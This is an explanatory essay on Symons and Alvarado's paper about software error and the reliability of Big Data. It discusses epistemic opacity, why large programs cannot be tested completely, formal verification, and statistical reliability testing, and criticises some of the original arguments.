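# "Can We Trust Big Data?": Symons and Alvarado on Software Error and the Reliability of Data-Driven Science

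## What does the paper argue about Big Data, and against whom?

"Big Data" is a loose name for computational methods that extract value from large and varied collections of data, such as search queries, purchases or social media posts. In *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016), John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue that the results of these methods depend on software too large for anyone to find all its errors by testing, and that standard statistics generally can't be used to estimate the errors that remain. They think people need to understand this before deciding how much to trust such systems or how powerful to let them become.

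Symons and Alvarado were both philosophers at the University of Kansas. Their paper appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society*, in a special theme on Critical Data Studies, the interdisciplinary field that examines the social, political and epistemic assumptions behind the use of data. Their subject, software testing, is a slightly odd fit there. The theme's editors, Andrew Iliadis and Federica Russo, in *Critical data studies* (2016), introduce articles on farm data and corporate power, police killings in Los Angeles, and crisis data after the earthquakes in Haiti and Nepal. Symons and Alvarado call themselves friendly critics of the field and aim to bring it into contact with philosophers who study computer models and simulations.

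Symons and Alvarado also have a political motive. They argue that nobody can judge what a company or a government does with Big Data until someone has worked out what the technology allows its users to know. One of their examples is border security software that scores travellers for risk using details such as route and choice of meal. If nobody knows how the software goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether it flags the right people.

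### A definition by method

Symons and Alvarado quickly reject size as a way to define Big Data. They trace the term to a 1997 paper about work at NASA's Ames Research Center, where data sets of more than 100 gigabytes overwhelmed the engineers' desktop machines. Ordinary storage now exceeds that. They also take up danah boyd and Kate Crawford's point in *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012) that people call all the Twitter messages on a topic Big Data, but not an old census, even though the census can be the larger data set.

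Symons and Alvarado adopt a 2011 definition from the firm International Data Corporation, which describes Big Data as a generation of technologies for economically extracting value from very large volumes of varied data by capturing and analysing it at high speed. The definition still refers to size, but they take from it a focus on statistical methods and computational tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* quotes them on this point.

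The argument begins by treating Big Data as a way of computing rather than just a lot of data. Doubts about the computing are then doubts about Big Data, and checking the quality of the data is not enough. Symons and his co-author Jack Horner had already coined the term "software-intensive science" for inquiry that depends essentially on software, and Symons and Alvarado call Big Data a paradigm case. To study Twitter trends, for example, a program searches millions of short texts for terms that occur together, then correlates those terms with the gender or location of the people who wrote them, which nobody could do by hand.

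Symons and Alvarado say that people who use Big Data generally depend on computers for a practical reason: there are too many data points to handle otherwise. Other scientists turn to computers because their equations have no exact solution. Symons and Alvarado call Big Data a relatively conservative use of computers. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller divides the history of simulation into three stages: numerical solution of hard equations after the Second World War, then models of idealised physical systems, then models of phenomena that have no underlying theory. Symons and Alvarado place Big Data between the first and second stages.

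### The "end of theory"

Symons and Alvarado's first opponents hold that enough data makes theory unnecessary. Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, put this most boldly in *The End of Theory* (2008), where he wrote that scientists with massive data could stop looking for models because "Correlation is enough." His best example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced genetic material from the ocean and found thousands of unknown species as statistical blips, without knowing what any of them looked like.

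Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger made a more moderate case in *The Rise of Big Data* (2013). One of their examples is the delivery company UPS, which puts sensors on vehicle parts and replaces a part when its heat or vibration matches a pattern that preceded earlier breakdowns. The company can do this without knowing what is wrong with the part.

Symons and Alvarado borrow a list of four claims that Rob Kitchin, a prominent author in Critical Data Studies, attributes to this camp:

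1. **Full resolution.** The data cover everything under study ("N = all"), so there is no need for samples.
2. **No prior theory.** Researchers can start without a model or a hypothesis.
3. **Agnostic data.** The data speak for themselves, free of human bias or framing.
4. **Domain transcendence.** Unrestricted pattern-finding does away with scientific specialisation.

Symons and Alvarado reject the whole outlook, which they say rests on the false assumption that more data means better inquiry. They add their own objection to the first claim, arguing that many Big Data problems change in real time, so nobody ever has all the data.

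It is unclear whether many people held all four claims. Symons and Alvarado repeat a report that Anderson never believed the thesis and wrote the essay to provoke. They also quote a passage about no longer always looking for deeper reasons, but Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger, who wrote it, concede directly afterward that knowing causes is "desirable". Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger also say that researchers still need statistics, and they admit that Google's system for tracking flu from search queries may have overestimated the number of cases. So this part of the paper argues mostly against Anderson's essay, which is easy to refute.

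### The critics of Big Data

The second dispute is with critics who also reject the claim that Big Data brings the end of theory, mainly Kitchin, and boyd and Crawford. Symons and Alvarado agree with their conclusion but find their reasons inadequate. They read these critics as objecting that people, who are biased, choose what data to collect and how to clean and interpret it. They accept this but call it a relatively trivial observation, since it holds for every kind of inquiry and philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn and Helen Longino had made the point long before. Symons and Alvarado conclude that the field's tools are "excessively anthropocentric" and miss what is distinctive about the technology.

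This criticism is only partly fair. The line Symons and Alvarado quote from boyd and Crawford, that claims to objectivity rest on "subjective observations and choices", is as general as they say. But boyd and Crawford also write a good deal about machinery in the same article. They call for considering "the inbuilt flaws of the machine tools" and warn that internet data suffer from outages and losses that get worse when researchers combine data sets. They also give an example of a spurious pattern, in which data mining linked the S&P 500 stock index to butter production in Bangladesh.

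The most telling passage concerns Twitter. Many researchers received only about 10 percent or 1 percent of public messages. Because it was unclear how the company picked them, the researchers could not tell what their sample represented. This problem is close to the worry that Symons and Alvarado go on to raise about software, not a truism about human inquiry. In both cases, people don't know enough about a distribution to make a statistical claim.

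Symons and Alvarado treat Kitchin similarly. In their own summary, he traces sampling bias to the technology, the collection methods and the categories that sort the data. They then restate this as a point about "subjective limitations and biases of the agents", which leaves out the technology. Not everyone else who wrote about data and society had overlooked opacity. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning in the same journal in the same year, one of them a variant of the concept Symons and Alvarado use.

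A narrower criticism of boyd and Crawford is easier to defend. They worry about problems with the data, access to it and its interpretation, but they don't ask whether the program that analyses the data contains mistakes, or how anyone would find them. Symons and Alvarado want to address these questions.

### Epistemic opacity

For this they turn to the philosophy of simulation, which had a quarrel of its own. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that they do, because machines now carry out steps in science that no human can follow. He gave two definitions:

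- A process is **epistemically opaque** to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of that process.
- A process is **essentially epistemically opaque** to X if and only if the nature of X makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

The epistemically relevant elements are, roughly, the ones that bear on whether the result is justified. Humphreys allows them to vary with the kind of process, and notes that one reader of a proof may count a step as relevant while another finds it too trivial to matter. Under the first definition, a process is opaque to an agent who doesn't know even one of these elements at a given time, so the opacity can lift as the agent learns more. The second definition includes no time, because no amount of study would help an agent of that kind. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational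 science are opaque to humans in this second way, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

Symons and Alvarado acknowledge that opacity in the first sense is old. In large scientific collaborations, no single member follows the entire process. A writer at Crooked Timber (2026) goes back much further, to "sympathy", which was long the name for mechanisms whose start and end people could see but whose intermediate process was hidden. Symons and Alvarado argue that computational methods add new sources of opacity.

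The first is legacy code, old code that current programmers struggle to understand, perhaps because its language has fallen out of favour. It may work well even though nobody knows exactly how. Starting again is often too expensive, and a system such as flight control can't stop while engineers rebuild it, so they patch it as it runs and work around the parts they don't understand. Symons and Alvarado contrast this with a scientific instrument whose inner workings are well understood. They cite Humphreys here, but his article mentions legacy software only in a list of practical constraints on modellers, so the link to opacity is largely theirs. Legacy code also seems to fit the first definition better than the second, since nothing in human nature prevents a patient enough engineer from working out what it does.

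Weak emergence is a better candidate for the essential kind. The term covers patterns that nobody programmed or expected and that appear only when a simulation runs. Humphreys has in mind agent-based models, in which many simple units follow local rules and form a large-scale pattern. Nobody can deduce the pattern from the rules beforehand, so the only way to find it is to run the program.

A referee asked Symons and Alvarado how opacity differs from the familiar idea of a black box. They answer that black box theory is a practical technique in which an analyst describes a system by its inputs and outputs and ignores its internal workings, whereas opacity concerns what someone knows or doesn't know. Every black box problem is therefore a case of opacity, but not every case of opacity is a black box problem, and many black boxes are not essentially opaque. For example, someone can open a sealed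 amplifier to examine it, but users of a large program may be unable to follow what it does when it runs, even if its source code is public.

Humphreys defines essential opacity by the nature of the agent, but Symons and Alvarado want it to pick out features of the systems themselves, and they leave this mismatch unresolved. Alvarado (2021) addresses it directly in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, which argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the agent's limitations at all.

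### What counts as an error

Symons and Alvarado use "error" to mean "the many ways in which a software system may fail", such as erroneous calculations, implementations and results. They are less interested in the errors themselves than in what the people who rely on the software can know about them.

This very broad meaning covers a mistyped instruction, a rounding problem, and even a flawless program built on a bad model. In later work, Symons and Horner use "error" more strictly, to mean a program's failure to satisfy its specification, the statement of what it is required to do. Suppose a specification requires a program to estimate flu cases with a poor formula. If the program computes the formula correctly, it contains no error in the strict sense, but it does in the 2016 sense because its estimates are wrong.

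The difference affects what an argument about error can show. Facts about a program's structure are relevant to whether its code meets the specification, but much less relevant to whether the formula suited the world. Others draw the line elsewhere, as Symons and Alvarado acknowledge. They cite Luciano Floridi and two colleagues, who hold that software always does what its designers made it do, so every fault comes from outside it. Symons and Alvarado don't settle the matter, and they use the wide meaning throughout the paper.

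### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument goes like this:

1. Big Data depends essentially on software.
2. Software can contain errors, and how far its results deserve trust depends on its error distribution, meaning how often errors occur and where.
3. To learn the error distribution of a program, people must either test every path (every possible route of execution through it) or test some paths and infer the rest statistically.
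4. Each conditional statement can multiply the number of paths, so nobody can test every path in a program of the size that Big Data requires.
5. Standard statistical inference assumes that errors have some degree of random distribution, and nobody can know this about a program without testing all of it.
6. Dividing the program into modules and testing each one does not remove the problem, because the interactions between modules create new, untested paths.
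7. Therefore the users of Big Data cannot, in general, determine the error distribution of the software they depend on.
8. Therefore they need to understand this limit before they decide how much to trust the results.

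## Why can the software not be tested completely, and could proof replace testing?

The claim that nobody can test every path in a large program comes from Symons and Horner's *Software Intensive Science* (2014), which supports it with a short calculation.

### Counting the paths

One of their examples is a program that checks, at line 5, whether a mass is below 10 units. If it is, the program jumps to line 100. Otherwise it goes on to line 6, so this conditional creates two possible paths. A second conditional whose outcome doesn't depend on the first splits each path again, making four, and a third independent one makes eight. In general, n independent yes-or-no conditionals in a row give 2^n paths. A program of M lines with one such conditional every N lines has M/N conditionals, so it has 2^(M/N) paths.

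Symons and Horner estimate that real programs have about one conditional every ten lines, which gives these figures:

| Lines | Conditionals | Paths | Time at one test per second | Time at 10^18 tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | almost none |
| 300 | 30 | about 10^9 | 34 years | a billionth of a second |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 10^30 | 3 × 10^12 ages of the universe | 40,000 years |

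(They get 10^13 ages of the universe for the last program, because they round the age down to 10^17 seconds, which is only about 3 billion years.) A program of 1,000 lines is tiny, and scientific programs of 100,000 lines are common.

Even much faster testing would not make a complete test practical. The rate in the last column, 10^18 per second, is the top of the range that Symons and Horner give for simple arithmetic operations on modern computers. No machine could run a whole test in the time of one operation, but even if it could, the 1,000-line program would take 40,000 years, and ten more lines would make it 80,000. A later paper, *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (Symons and Horner, 2016), describes a hypothetical automatic tester limited only by the time light takes to cross one metre. It would still need about 10^4 lifetimes of the universe.

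Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, argue that running the tests in parallel would not solve the problem, because someone must collect the results, and this takes longer the more machines there are. Their formula seems to assume that results come in one at a time, whereas machines could merge them in stages. But they hardly need the formula, since a rate of 10^18 tests per second is already equivalent to a billion machines each running a billion tests per second.

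The 2014 paper contains an arithmetic error. It sets the threshold for software-intensive science at about 10^8 paths, equates this with 300 lines, and says that a 300-line program is the largest typical one that anyone could test in 5 to 10 years. But 2^30 is about 10^9, not 10^8, so testing a 300-line program at one path per second would take about 34 years. The limit for 5 to 10 years of testing is around 280 lines. The error hardly matters, because every ten additional lines double the work, so a tenfold mistake moves the threshold by only about 33 lines. Even at 10^18 tests per second, the limit for ten years of testing would be about 880 lines.

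### Do real programs have that many paths?

The formula is more open to objection than the arithmetic, because it holds only if each conditional can go either way whatever happened before. Suppose a program sorts people by age by checking whether the age is 0, then whether it is 1, and so on up to 99, stopping at the first match. This program has 100 conditionals but only 101 paths, one for each possible match and one for no match. Someone could test them all in under two minutes.

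Some paths can never run. If a program checks whether a person is under 18 and later checks whether the same person is over 65, no input can pass both checks. Path complexity counts every route through the diagram of the program's control flow, including impossible ones like this. The number of possible inputs also limits how many paths can run. If a program always follows the same path for the same input, and its only input is a 16-bit number, it can't take more than 65,536 paths.

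A referee suggested counting inputs instead of paths. Symons and Horner reply that they are considering all possible software, including programs with as many relevant inputs as paths. That is fair for a general claim. But it makes 2^(M/N) a worst case for a program without loops, and the 2014 paper presents it as the figure for a typical program. (Loops make things worse, since each extra round can add paths.)

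Thomas McCabe's 1976 measure of complexity counts only independent paths, roughly a basic set from which all the others can be built. It gives 101 both for the age program and for 100 independent conditionals in a row. Symons and Horner prefer their own measure because it captures all the ways a program could run. This seems right for studying errors, since an error can depend on a particular combination of outcomes.

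Large programs can't be tested completely even if most of their conditionals depend on one another. A 100,000-line program has about 10,000 conditionals. If only one in a hundred were independent of the rest, there would still be 2^100 paths.

The argument overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that testing a path once is enough to establish whether the path is correct. Hähnle, in *Program and Code* (2022), discusses a short procedure in the programming language Java that has a single path, takes a whole number and returns the next one. It works for every number that Java can store in 32 bits except the largest, 2^31 − 1, where the result wraps around to −2^31. Testing a million random inputs would almost certainly miss this error.

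### What weaker testing leaves unchecked

Instead of trying to test every path, programmers use coverage criteria, rules about how much of a program the tests must exercise. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line at least once, and branch coverage requires them to make every conditional come out both true and false. Very few tests can be enough to meet these criteria. For 100 independent conditionals in a row, two tests achieve branch coverage, one with every conditional true and one with every conditional false, which leaves 2^100 − 2 paths untested.

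The tests can then miss errors that depend on combinations. Suppose a program's first conditional sets a number d to 0 on yes and to 1 on no. The second divides by d on yes and does nothing on no. Testing yes-no and no-yes runs every branch without a failure, but yes-yes divides by zero. Symons and Horner make a similar point about tests that exercise each "logical function" of a program, or each separate job it does. A function typically contains about ten conditionals, so it can have around 1,000 paths, and a test may run only one of them.

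How much incomplete testing matters depends on what the software is used for. Symons and Horner point out that nobody needs to know how an airbag controller behaves above 300 miles per hour. A pacemaker could cause fibrillation if it entered an untested path, so its designers keep the number of paths very low. In other software, untested paths are a problem because good behaviour on one path is little evidence of good behaviour on the next. Lawrence Paulson's *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) compares software to a car that drives beautifully "but might explode if exactly 26 leaves" blow underneath it.

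### Would it help to test the modules separately?

Another way to limit the exponential growth in paths is to divide the program into modules. If the 1,000-line program is split into ten modules with ten conditionals each, each module has 1,024 paths. Testing every path in all ten modules then takes 10,240 tests, or less than three hours at one test per second.

Symons and Alvarado reply that interactions between the modules create new paths. The arithmetic supports this, because ten such modules in a row have 1,024^10 combined paths, which is 2^100 again.

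Still, not every combined path needs its own test. If a module does its job for every input it can receive, and affects other modules only through its output, it doesn't matter which path led to it. But it is hard to know that both conditions hold. Modules often share memory or files, and Hähnle's procedure shows that a module can pass a test on its only path and still fail on some input. Someone has to establish both conditions by reasoning, which goes beyond testing. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, doubted that even reasoning could verify a big system by combining many small verifications, because real systems are full of patches and ad hoc fixes.

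Symons and Alvarado support their reply with a bad example. They say that after more than 70 years of climate modelling, the difficulty of integrating so many models has held accuracy to "merely a day per decade", and they cite a 2015 article by Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet. But that article, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, is about weather forecasts, not climate models. The figure is also a rate of improvement, with a six-day forecast becoming about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. If anything, this shows that a large program with many interacting parts can keep improving although nobody has tested all its paths.

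### Proving instead of testing

The 2016 argument covers complete testing and statistical inference but leaves out a third option, proving that the program is correct.

Suppose a program starts with a total of 0 and goes through 100 independent conditionals, each of which adds 1 on yes and 2 on no. It has 2^100 paths, and its specification says that the final total must lie between 100 and 200. We can prove this without running the program by showing that after k conditionals the total always lies between k and 2k. This is true at the start, when k and the total are both 0. If it is true after k conditionals, it is true after k + 1, because the next one adds either 1 or 2. So it is true after all 100, on every path.

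The idea is about as old as the modern computer. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) writes that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each used this kind of method to prove a small program correct before Robert Floyd published the general form in 1967.

So a huge number of paths doesn't by itself prevent anyone from knowing that a program is free of errors. The philosopher Nicola Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, raised an objection along these lines while accepting Symons and Horner's main argument. As Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, report it, Angius pointed to two techniques:

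- **Static analysis.** A static analyser is a program that examines the text of another program for errors without running it.
- **Model checking.** A model checker takes a model of a program, usually a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, and searches it for any behaviour that breaks a stated requirement. If it finds one, it can give the programmer a counterexample.

Horner and Symons agree that static analysers and model checking are both useful, and that programmers use static analysers too little. But they say that static analysers can't account for values that only appear when the program runs, and that model checking is effective for models of software, not for the software itself.

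Their argument about static analysers seems too quick. An analyser doesn't need to know the exact value of a variable if it can work out a range, as the proof about totals did. This can cause false alarms, since a range may include values that never occur. Their argument about model checking is stronger, because a guarantee about the wrong model is worthless. Angius, however, compares model checking to physics, where people also reason about models and then have to find out whether the models fit. If the comparison holds, software shares this limit with the rest of science.

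Symons and Horner had also claimed that showing a program fits a well-behaved model generally takes about as long as testing all its paths. This is hard to reconcile with the successes they list five years later. Model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states and a control protocol for Philips stereo components. One found mistakes in the design of a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes, including some that would have made the buildings less resistant. States are not the same as paths, but a computer can clearly cover an enormous number of cases without going through them one by one.

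### No general method

In their 2019 paper, Symons and Horner ask whether any method could verify all software, that is, determine whether a program S satisfies a specification H. They want a method that needs no inspiration, runs automatically, handles programs that run at the same time, avoids exponential growth and finishes in finite time.

Symons and Alvarado acknowledge that Turing had, in a sense, already shown that no general method can verify every program against its specification. Such a method would have to handle the specification that a program eventually halts, so it could tell whether any program halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

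One might reply that engineers can set such specifications aside as a special case. Symons and Horner therefore offer a new proof that doesn't use the halting problem. It relies on the logician's sense of "model", which is any structure in which a given set of statements is true. In outline:

1. A program satisfies a specification only if every model of the specification has a structure-preserving map to some model of the program.
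2. Nearly all scientific and business software has to do arithmetic, so its specification includes at least some basic axioms of arithmetic.
3. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic, those axioms have infinitely many models with different structures.
4. Checking each model takes at least some minimum time, greater than zero.
5. Therefore checking them all takes infinite time.

A proof from a set of axioms holds in every model of those axioms, just as the proof about totals held on every path. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a verifier must check the models one at a time.

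A reviewer made a different objection, that most of these models contain extra "numbers" that nobody has in mind when they ask for arithmetic. Symons and Horner reply that nothing in principle stops a specification from including them. They also offer a variant that is supposed to need only the ordinary numbers. It takes a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, adds it to the axioms to get one model and adds its negation to get another, and then repeats this forever. The variant fails because the ordinary numbers, with ordinary addition and multiplication, form a single model in which the statement is either true or false.

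The halting problem already rules out a general method for completely verifying software. Symons and Horner make a stronger claim, that nobody can completely verify any program that has to do arithmetic. This claim depends on the new proof, and it would apply to almost every scientific program individually.

Elsewhere, Symons and Alvarado concede that model checking meets all the requirements for at least some systems, and that probably no practising researcher in verification is looking for a fully general method. But in their conclusion they say that every approach they considered is tractable only for small programs, nominally those with fewer than ten conditionals, which is hard to reconcile with circuits of 10^50 states.

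A method can work for a particular program even if no method works for every program. For example, a programmer can write a program that obviously halts without being able to decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

### What verifiers have achieved

De Millo and colleagues thought in 1979 that nobody would ever verify a system large and flexible enough for a real task. They pointed out that the field had not produced a single verification of a working system. They also argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, discussing and using it, and that nobody would do this with thousands of lines of tedious verification.

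They turned out to be wrong about what was possible. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the central part that controls what other programs may do. It has thousands of lines of code, far more than the 300-line threshold, and Paulson describes it as fully verified in all its functions. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. When researchers looked for bugs in C compilers, the ones they found in CompCert were in its unverified parts. Paulson concludes that people don't seem to find bugs in verified code.

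People no longer have to read these proofs, because computers check them. The ​proof checker must itself be verified, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, revised by Angius, Primiero and Turner (2025), it can be a relatively small program and so is usually easier to verify than the software it is used on. The same entry describes newer methods that combine logic with statistical analysis and allow formal checks of systems as large as Facebook's platform. These checks fall well short of proving that the whole platform does what it should.

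Proof is still expensive, and most software goes without it. Hähnle says this is true even of the software in pacemakers, ventilators, cars and planes. So a typical Big Data program today probably has no proof of correctness, even though the mathematics of paths doesn't rule one out.

The seL4 developers also continue to test. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test code that is assumed to be correct in the proof, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They even test verified code, to check that it does what people intended.

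### What a proof is about

James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which make physical machines do things. On this view, proof can't guarantee how a program will perform on a real computer, even in theory. This worry differs from Symons and Horner's because it would apply even to a program with a single path.

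Fetzer's article angered computer scientists. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten of them, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised them. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise quotes Hoare's claim that all the consequences of running a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text.

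Fetzer seems right that a proof can't guarantee how a program will run, since a memory chip can fail however good the proof is. But Barwise points out that all applied mathematics has this gap between a model and the thing it describes, and that the models of computers are better than most. Hähnle adds that the steps from a program's text to a running machine introduce very few errors. So Fetzer's argument is a good reason not to give up testing altogether, but a much weaker reason to reject proof.

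The specification is the more serious limit, at least for Big Data. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which somebody has to write. De Millo and colleagues point out that people's requirements start out informal, so the step of turning them into a formal specification must be informal too, and no proof can cover it. Writing the specification can also be a big job. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

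Even for Hähnle's small procedure, correctness depends on the specification. The program is wrong for one input if the specification is "return the next whole number", but correct if it is "return the next number, and wrap around at the end". Hähnle notes that most verification tools let users assume that the computer has unlimited whole numbers, which makes proofs easier but is, strictly speaking, false.

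A reader who had spent ten years on software for statistics and econometrics made a related complaint in *Letter to the Editor* (1979). The reader divided errors into bugs in the program and mistakes in the specification, and could not recall a single case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. That was before systems like seL4, and a proof would now be a good way to rule out bugs, but it would help much less with mistakes in the specification. For example, someone could in principle prove that the border software calculates every traveller's risk score exactly as specified, but the proof would not show whether the people with high scores are dangerous.

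## Can statistics estimate the errors that testing misses?

If nobody can test every path, and a typical Big Data program has no proof of correctness, we can only test part of the program and estimate the errors in the rest. Scientists routinely draw such inferences from samples. In Symons and Horner's example of measuring an object's temperature with a simple thermometer, about 100 readings are often enough to estimate the errors.

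Symons and Alvarado argue that statistics cannot estimate the software errors that testing misses. Standard statistical techniques, they say, require errors to be distributed with some degree of randomness. That is a reasonable assumption about natural systems, but a program's errors may have a non-random cause. For example, a programmer may have misunderstood one formula and used it in 20 places. Ruling out such causes would require testing everything, which would make statistical inference unnecessary.

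### Are software errors random variables?

The premise comes from Symons and Horner's 2014 paper. Statistics describes errors with random variables. A random variable is a rule that gives a number to each outcome of a chance process, such as 1 for a failed run of a program and 0 for a successful one. Symons and Horner write that random variables "admit of no conditionality" and conclude that, since programs are full of conditionals, we can't be sure statistics applies to them.

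This seems wrong as stated, because the rule can contain any number of conditionals. For example, a bet that pays $10 if a die shows six and nothing otherwise is a random variable whose randomness comes from the die.

Symons and Horner argue more carefully in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*. The formal definition of a random variable has more than ten conditions, and they say that someone could always write code whose errors violate one of them. If this code were added to an otherwise well-behaved program, a sample might include only the well-behaved part. The tester would then apply statistics without knowing that their use was invalid.

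The argument doesn't include an example of such code, and it is hard to think of one. If a program has a finite number of possible inputs and a tester picks among them with fixed probabilities, "1 for failure, 0 for success" automatically fits the definition. (A run that never ends can count as a failure after a time limit.) Ordinary statistics already accounts for the chance that a sample misses part of a program. If 1% of runs use the bad part, the chance that 3,000 random runs all miss it is about 1 in 12 trillion.

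Symons and Horner also say that we assume, rather than know, the random variable for any population that nobody has surveyed completely. But the same is true of the thermometer, so this doesn't separate software from the rest of science.

### The sample-size formula

In 2014, Symons and Horner added that sampling would be hopeless even if statistics did apply. Suppose a tester wants to check whether a program's errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They say that the required sample size is

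K = a^D

where a depends on the level of confidence and D is the program's path complexity. At 90% confidence, a is 100. So a program with one path needs 100 samples, and a program with two paths needs 10,000. At their threshold of 10^8 paths, K is 100^(10^8), or a 1 followed by 200 million zeros.

The formula can't be right for this purpose, because it makes sampling much harder than testing everything. By Symons and Horner's own count, a complete test of a program with two paths takes two tests, and one with 10^8 paths takes 10^8. The mistake seems to be treating each path as a separate dimension, as if the tester had to learn how the errors on each path vary with the errors on all the others. To find out how often a program fails, the tester has to estimate only one number, which doesn't require a bell curve.

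### Severe testing

Symons and Alvarado also discuss the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that a hypothesis earns trust by surviving tests that would probably have exposed it if it were false. In their summary, a hypothesis H passes a severe test if:

1. the data agree with H, and
2. if H were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with H less well.

For example, if a good spell-checker finds nothing wrong with an essay, the claim that the essay has no misspelt words has passed a severe test, but the spell-checker hasn't tested whether the essay's facts are right.

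Symons and Alvarado report that Wendy Parker, another philosopher, applies this idea to simulations. In Parker's view, simulation results are good evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that they fit it and would not have fitted it if it were false. This is hard to check for a forecast, because the data don't exist yet. Parker proposes testing separately for each source of error that could have produced the result. Parker lists the kinds of error that can affect a simulation, but grants that there may be no way to estimate the size of some of them.

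Symons and Alvarado don't explain how untested paths undermine this, but the reason is probably that a test counts as severe only if we know it would probably have caught an error. We can't know that if the test covered a tiny fraction of the paths and the errors could be anywhere.

This is a good objection to the claim that a large program has passed a severe test for containing no errors, but a much weaker one to claims about how often the program fails.

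### Drawing the runs at random

Researchers in software reliability have a standard way to test claims about how often a program fails. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) recommend choosing test cases at random, with each case as likely to be chosen as it is to occur in real use. They call this set of probabilities the operational profile. Because the tester chooses the runs at random, the errors can follow any pattern, just as a pollster who picks voters at random doesn't need them to form their opinions at random.

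The objection that software is too deterministic for probability is old. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Littlewood (2015) says that hearing it again "took me back forty years". Littlewood accepts that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances recur. But probability still applies because nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail.

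Suppose a program has an unknown probability p of failing on each run, and a tester draws 3,000 independent runs from the operational profile without seeing a failure. The probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is just under 5% if p is 0.1% and even lower if p is higher. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4,600 runs without a failure, or 6,635 runs with exactly one.

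This calculation doesn't use the number of paths. A 1,000-line program may have 2^100 paths, and 3,000 runs cover almost none of them. The untested paths may well contain many errors. But if those errors together affected 0.1% or more of real runs, at least one would probably have shown up.

This is also a severe test, in Mayo's sense, of the hypothesis that the program fails on fewer than 0.1% of runs. If the hypothesis were false, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing a failure.

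Engineers used this method as part of testing the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends probabilistic testing.

### When does the calculation hold?

Testing requires a person or program that can recognise a wrong output, which Strigini and Littlewood call an oracle. Their formulas allow for an oracle that misses some failures. If it detects only half of them, 3,000 runs with no detected failures show only that the failure probability is below 0.2%. Some Big Data programs have no obvious oracle. Researchers can check an estimate of flu cases against doctors' reports a few weeks later, but if border software gives a traveller a high risk score and officials turn the traveller away, they may never learn whether the score was right.

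The sample also has to match real use. Engineers can achieve this for a reactor's protection system by simulating the reactor. It is harder for business software, because people find uses for it that its designers never imagined. Strigini and Littlewood warn that a sample that doesn't match real use can, in theory, make the estimate wrong by any amount. The runs also need to be independent, and they aren't if one run leaves something in memory that affects the next.

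Finally, the software has to stay the same. A repair can introduce a new error, so in some safety-critical work, such as nuclear power, assessors treat any changed program as a new one and restart the count. A company that updates its program every week, as web companies often do, would have to complete all 3,000 runs within the week. This is possible if each run takes a few seconds and the oracle is automatic, but not if a person has to check each result.

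So the reply to Symons and Alvarado works only under certain conditions, which many Big Data systems probably don't meet. But these conditions concern how people use and check the software, not how many conditionals it contains.

### Very low failure rates

Sampling can't establish extremely low failure rates before a system goes into use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. They calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some period without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, that person would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000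 years.

Repairing errors as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In data from one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time the program could then run before failing again, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. This happens because the errors that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

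Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and say that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. But as the tests get longer, doubts about the oracle and the test equipment begin to matter more than the number of runs. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that one numerical limit applies to all software. Littlewood estimates that the critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have achieved about 10^-8 failures per hour, but showing this took hundreds of millions of hours in service.

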